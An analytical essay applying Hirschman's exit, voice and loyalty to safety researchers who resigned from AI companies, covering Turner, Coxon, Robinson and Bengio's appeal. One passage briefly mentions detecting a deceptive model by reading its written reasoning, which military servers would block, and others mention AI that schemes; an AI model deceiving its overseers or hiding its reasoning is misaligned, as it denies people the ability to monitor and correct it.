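Threatening to resign can give an employee more influence, because managers who might lose her have a reason to listen. But she can resign only once, and the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained most. Hirschman saw this with Nigeria's state railways, which gave poor service even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the railways could do without their money because the government covered the losses. An AI company with billions of dollars from investors may also hardly notice losing a few safety researchers.

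Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first sign of trouble, which gives their complaints time to work, but it can also trap them. Hirschman observed that when an organization harms the public, its members may stay to prevent something worse, and feel more needed as the harm grows. Because people who quit still have to live with what the organization does, Hirschman saw resigning as a way to continue the argument from outside.

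### Can safety staff bargain like star researchers?

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that researchers at AI companies have unusual power because they are scarce. One technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. OpenAI's employees used this power in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back.

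Companies still compete hard for the best-known people. Google once paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced two days later that he was going to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Safety staff have only some power to disrupt a company by resigning. Losing someone who knows how to train the next model may delay it, but losing an alignment researcher may have no effect on the schedule or even speed it up. A tester has more leverage when a rule requires her report before a launch, but the company can ask someone else to write it.

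Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought hard about whether resigning in protest would help before he left in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) wrote that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might care about ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. He also expected a large group to break up, because Google could offer its most senior members a $15 million bonus to stay, and the others would give up when they couldn't tell who was still committed. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

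Safety staff can also embarrass a company that advertises its caution, and the embarrassment matters more when the company is about to sell shares to the public. The staff need the public to believe them, but they don't need to be hard to replace.

### Leaving to start a competitor

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI thanked him publicly and said it looked forward to working with the group. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

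Few people who resign in protest can start a rival company, because it takes the skills to build a leading model and investors willing to pay for it. Anthropic's founders could, and this let them write their own rules. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably encouraged the others, but the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its November 2023 summit, so the order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom.

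The new company also gave later dissenters, including Jan Leike, somewhere to go. In Hirschman's terms, this made an OpenAI researcher's threat to leave more believable, but it also made leaving easier for OpenAI's internal critics.

The main criticism of Anthropic's founders is that they added a strong competitor to the race that worried them. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly without Anthropic, or whether the founders could have restrained it by staying. The Superalignment team's experience makes it seem doubtful that staying would have worked, though that team had fewer senior people than the group that left in 2020.

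### The unanswered proposal at Google DeepMind

Turner tried most of the other options before he resigned. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner wanted Google to refuse too. He collected signatures from about 250 colleagues on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March he got Dean and several colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

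He then used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for Google's government contracts. It ruled out weapons that choose targets without human control, as well as AI profiling of people without specific suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay each by up to ten days. Executives could overrule it but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff.

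Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On April 1, Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner says he never got an evaluation. In late April, news came out that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner left, and he published his account on July 15.

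Turner objected to a contract rather than a model's release, but his objection also raised a safety problem. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Google's staff couldn't read that reasoning on isolated military servers, and Turner doubted that the military would have people trained to do it.

Two more DeepMind employees, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over military work in October. Liguori objected to current contracts, not to a speculative AI apocalypse (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google told the BBC that it reviewed such contracts through a consistent process, gave staff safe ways to raise concerns and had strict policies against retaliation (Wang Zhicheng, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Liguori said people at Google still feared retaliation. Turner's account suggests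 a different weakness, because his proposal reached the right people but none of them had to answer it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. CTV News' *They're playing with our lives* reports that he had worked on pre-training, not safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

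Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone to build such powerful systems. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call the work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to make it cut corners later. His complaint was therefore about the direction of the industry, whereas Turner's followed a specific proposal that made no progress.

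Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up money made him more credible, but he had little time to change anything from inside.

According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but the two differed on the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. In an essay published four days after the resignation, Amodei called for pacing AI development but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei had lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

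### David Robinson and the care of nuclear plants

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the work on safety reports for 12 launches. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later, Robinson called the company's culture "broken" in an interview for Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

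Robinson wants AI companies to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where overlapping protections keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Suppose Corvane runs three checks on each model, and each check misses one danger in ten. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss only one danger in a thousand. But if all three teams are rushing to meet the same launch date, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the share that gets past all three could be much closer to one in ten. A fourth rushed check would add little. This is a good reason to worry about a company's culture as well as its procedures.

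The comparison has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail far better than anyone understands a new AI model, and a reactor's design changes little over decades. Robinson partly answers this by calling for a new science of controlling autonomous systems. He also thinks new rules and laws won't be enough. That may be right, but nuclear plant operators did not become careful through culture alone. American plants have government inspectors on site, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 their owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

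### Should people who care about safety leave?

On October 8, 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, appealed to researchers at the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stayed. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough. He also rejected the argument that each company has to win because otherwise China or a less responsible competitor would.

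Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that won't scheme. He wrote that it needed people and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His interest in hiring doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave a way to keep working on the problem.

Some of the frankest statements from people who stayed came a month earlier, in reply to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI that is hard to check, added that employees were generally more worried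 the more senior they were, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Their posts explain their fears better than their reasons for staying. Joe Benton, who used to work for Hubinger, gave the usual reason for staying in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

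The argument that someone else would take over is a better reason to stay in some jobs than in others. If a safety tester leaves and someone less careful replaces her, the company may miss a danger she would have caught. But a researcher who makes models more capable can't easily claim both that she is hard to replace and that someone equally good would take her job tomorrow. If she is hard to replace, leaving slows the company down. Otherwise, her leaving makes little difference to the AI race, but she also gives up little influence.

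Turner also objects to the argument that staying keeps a "seat at the table". He argues that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract, yet the employees who raised ethical concerns won no binding concessions. The contract is a fair test because it concerned a danger that DeepMind's leaders had publicly promised to avoid. But we can't tell from it what Google would have signed without Hassabis and those employees, and Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, which insiders have to run.

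Staff have options between staying silent and leaving the field. Some signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter without resigning. Benton left Anthropic in August to join METR, where he can press for outside checks on AI companies. Those who stay would benefit from deciding in advance what would make them leave, and telling someone. Otherwise they can fall into Hirschman's trap, where each new danger becomes another reason to stay.

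### Did the resignations change company decisions?

No public evidence shows that any of these resignations changed a major release decision. Google had already signed the contract when Turner left. OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused either decision, though he may have argued for caution before he left. About six weeks after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, so it was evidently still able to produce its safety reports without him.

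The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. Amodei's essay followed within days, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models on November 30. But paddo describes a coordinated launch for the essay involving four chief executives, which probably took more than four days to arrange. The November pause also followed a summer of hacking incidents and months of worry among Anthropic's staff. Timing alone can't show how much the resignation contributed to the essay, the pause, or OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, which came 20 days after Coxon's post.

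Turner probably had more effect before he left. The New York Times reported in March that the court brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, because the company might back out later. At most, the brief delayed the contract.

Dean left Google in August to found a start-up with several other top researchers, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Turner praised him for honoring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. If Dean left over the deal, he gave up his leverage three months after Google signed it.

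Departing employees clearly changed one company policy. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares within days of Vox's reports about its exit agreements. The former employees' complaint was specific, documents supported it, and OpenAI could easily fix the problem. By contrast, Turner wanted Google to risk a conflict with the government, and Coxon wanted both companies to consider giving up the race.

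### What happens to the people who stay?

Hirschman's theory suggests that resignations will leave a team less willing to object. Suppose three of Corvane's ten testers are willing to send the chief executive a written objection. All three resign over a launch, and Corvane fills their jobs within a month. It still has ten testers, but perhaps none who would send such an objection. A safety team could lose influence this way without any reorganization or lasting drop in headcount.

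Nobody has measured whether this happened at OpenAI after the 2024 departures. At Anthropic, Coxon's resignation at first had the opposite effect, because Hubinger and Marks publicly supported him. Two OpenAI safety employees also said the companies should slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private opinion once they see others doing so. Coxon had little authority, but he made it easier for people with more of it to speak.

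That openness may not last. OpenAI later fired Balesni and Korbak, who had posted their criticisms in the same week as Coxon. Whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues may hesitate to post criticisms of their own.

### Public attention and law

Coxon's resignation had its clearest effect on public attention. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's drew 6.1 million in 2024, and the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people with stronger credentials had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

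The message therefore can't be the main reason for the difference. Hubinger's support probably helped, as did the summer's hacking incidents. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against new data centers during 2026, so more people were ready to think badly of AI companies. He also warns that posts can spread because they are already spreading, whether or not they are true. View counts measure how many times the warning was seen, not how many people believed it.

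Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders was already drafting the bill before Coxon resigned, so the resignation wasn't the reason for it, though it may have brought it more attention.

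The link to proposed law is stronger for OpenAI's exit agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned the company about them in August 2024, before he introduced his bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Former employees had shown him a specific problem that a law could fix, whereas lawmakers had to work out what to do about Coxon's warning.
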